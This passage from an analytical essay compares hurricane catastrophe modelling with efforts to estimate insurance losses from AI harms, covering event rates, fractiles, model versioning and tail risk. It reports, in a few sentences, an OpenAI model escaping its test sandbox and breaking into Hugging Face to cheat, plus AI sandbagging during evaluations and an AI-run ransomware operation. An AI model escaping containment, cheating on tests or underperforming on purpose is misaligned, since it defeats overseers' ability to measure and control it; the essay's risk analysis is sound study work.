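The framework includes a grid where insurers can mark which of their policies would respond to each AI harm, but it gives no rates or modelled losses. It also identifies a problem with exposure data, which is that an outside scan can show that a company uses a particular AI model but can't easily show what the company uses it for. Missing details about buildings could double a modelled typhoon loss, and whether a company's AI drafts emails or makes payments matters at least as much.

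The table shows how much of a catastrophe model each effort supplies.

| | Events | Rates | Losses | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Nine cyber scenarios | Yes, mostly from a language model | Average damage per attack | No |
| Carpenter and colleagues | New scenarios each round | Underwriters would estimate them | Underwriters would estimate them | Possible, if underwriters gave full distributions |
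| US terrorism data call | One scenario a year | No | Insurers' own estimates | No |
| Laux and colleagues | Six families | No | No | No |

### Which insurance practices carry over

Modelers of AI harm could start by estimating the rate of events separately from the loss per event, as catastrophe models do. Suppose an attack with a 1% annual rate costs $1 billion, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If AI makes such attacks either ten times as frequent or ten times as costly, the expected loss rises to $100 million. A single forecast of "AI risk" can't distinguish the two cases, but a reinsurer that covers only losses above $2 billion per event would pay nothing in the first and up to $8 billion after an attack in the second.

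Averaging the number of attacks and their success rate separately can understate the expected number of successes, because the two can rise together. If AI is equally likely to be weak, with 10 attacks a year and a 10% success rate, or strong, with 100 attacks and a 50% success rate, the expected number of successes is 25.5 a year. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives only 16.5. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by estimating parameters for a given AI capability, but they don't model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers.

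Reporting fractiles beside the mean takes almost no extra work and shows skew that the mean alone would not. In the ransomware scenario, the mean of the human experts' distribution lay above its 75th percentile, so at least three-quarters of the simulated values were below the mean. The fractiles need a label stating that they describe an *expected* loss, since an insurer used to EP curves could easily mistake the 95th percentile for a 20-year loss.

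Analysts should also keep each model's output. The nine cyber models describe different kinds of attack, much as wind and earthquake models describe different perils, so an analyst should add their losses instead of averaging them. The two sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario do compete. Averaging them would hide a gap that can exceed a factor of ten, which is one of the most useful results in the study. The five simulated specialists are one language model with five prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence, much like agreement among five runs of one vendor's hurricane model.

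Version records matter more for AI than for hurricanes because the AI hazard can change as quickly as the model of it. Insurance Business' *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal* reports that updates to storm models could soon take days instead of months, but the storms themselves change slowly. A useful record for AI would include the AI system that attackers are assumed to have, the safeguards on it, the version of the benchmark and the date of the experts' answers. If a language model supplied any estimates, the record should also include its version and prompts. Analysts could then change one item at a time, as Aon did when it ran old and new hurricane models on the same Texas portfolio.

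### Where the comparison fails

Rival hurricane models share some physics. They all have winds weakening over land, though vendors can disagree about how fast. No similar law connects a benchmark score to the number of successful attacks, so two experts can differ by a factor of ten without either making an obvious mistake. The best argument for modelling AI losses anyway is that catastrophe models rely on physics less than they appear to. Most vulnerability curves come from expert judgement, and insurers estimate terrorism losses without any law of how terrorists behave. Carpenter and colleagues add that AI catastrophes would often cause familiar kinds of damage, which insurers already have to consider in other scenarios. This argument works well for the cost of a cyberattack, but it is much weaker for the rate of attacks and weaker still for loss of control, where Murray and colleagues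 acknowledge that there is no baseline without AI.

The record of events is also far shorter than the hurricane record. According to Laux and colleagues, the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by an AI agent dates to July 2026. But modellers can find errors without waiting for a catastrophe, for example if a model predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware damage and claims stay flat. Murray and colleagues also want to register predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers. They admit that real-world trends will be hard to interpret, because AI capabilities and attacks are changing at the same time. Such tests also mostly concern frequent, moderate losses, which have never been enough to determine the tail of a hurricane loss curve either.

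A short record also makes it easier to leave out a whole type of event. Murray and colleagues chose mostly familiar scenarios, reasoning that entirely new ones would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Their nine cyber models all involve human attackers who use AI. Laux and colleagues report that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox and, without anyone telling it to, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. That incident belongs in the next catalogue, although one incident doesn't show that such events make up much of the risk.

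Attack rates can change during a single policy. A security practitioner told the Actuarial Review that an attacker who could once carry out 10 attacks a week might now manage 100. If the rate of attacks doubles every six months, the average rate over a one-year policy is 2.16 times the rate on the first day, so a premium based on the first day would cover less than half of the expected claims. Murray and colleagues deal with this well by making AI capability an input to the model. When a developer releases a new AI model, the analyst runs the benchmark and looks up the matching rate without asking the experts again. Insurers do something similar when they switch to a hurricane catalogue for a warm Atlantic. The method works until AI can solve the hardest task in the benchmark. After that, the score stops rising even if the danger keeps growing, and someone has to choose new tasks and ask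 the experts about them.

AI developers can also respond to the estimate. A high estimate might lead a developer to add safeguards that prevent the predicted harm, which would make the forecast look wrong. A developer facing a legal limit on risk might instead look for tests that give a lower score. Murray and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which an AI system performs below its real ability during testing. Sandbagging would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

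Part of this problem exists in property insurance too. Towns tighten building codes after seeing loss estimates, and vendors handle this by modelling the houses as they are now. An AI estimate can likewise apply to a stated set of safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest also multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. If that chance is 30%, and attackers without such access cause no extra harm, an extra loss of $20 million a year falls to $6 million. Stating the safeguards deals with developers who respond honestly to an estimate. For manipulated tests, the closest remedy in insurance is to have someone other than the developer choose and run the tests.

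The hardest case for a loss model is a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay claims or learn from it. An insurer sets capital so that it can meet claims, and assumes that courts, banks and policyholders will still exist afterwards. Catastrophe bonds and government backstops might cover a $100 billion loss, but no contract can compensate for the death of a large share of humanity. The best argument for estimating such a risk anyway is that the estimate can guide prevention. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. That limit doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay.

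Aviation regulators can check an estimated failure rate against worn parts, near misses and crashes. An insurer can likewise raise its estimate after a flood and charge more the following year. A large enough AI catastrophe may leave no later chance to correct the estimate or the premium, so modellers would have to learn from smaller accidents, whose causes may be different.
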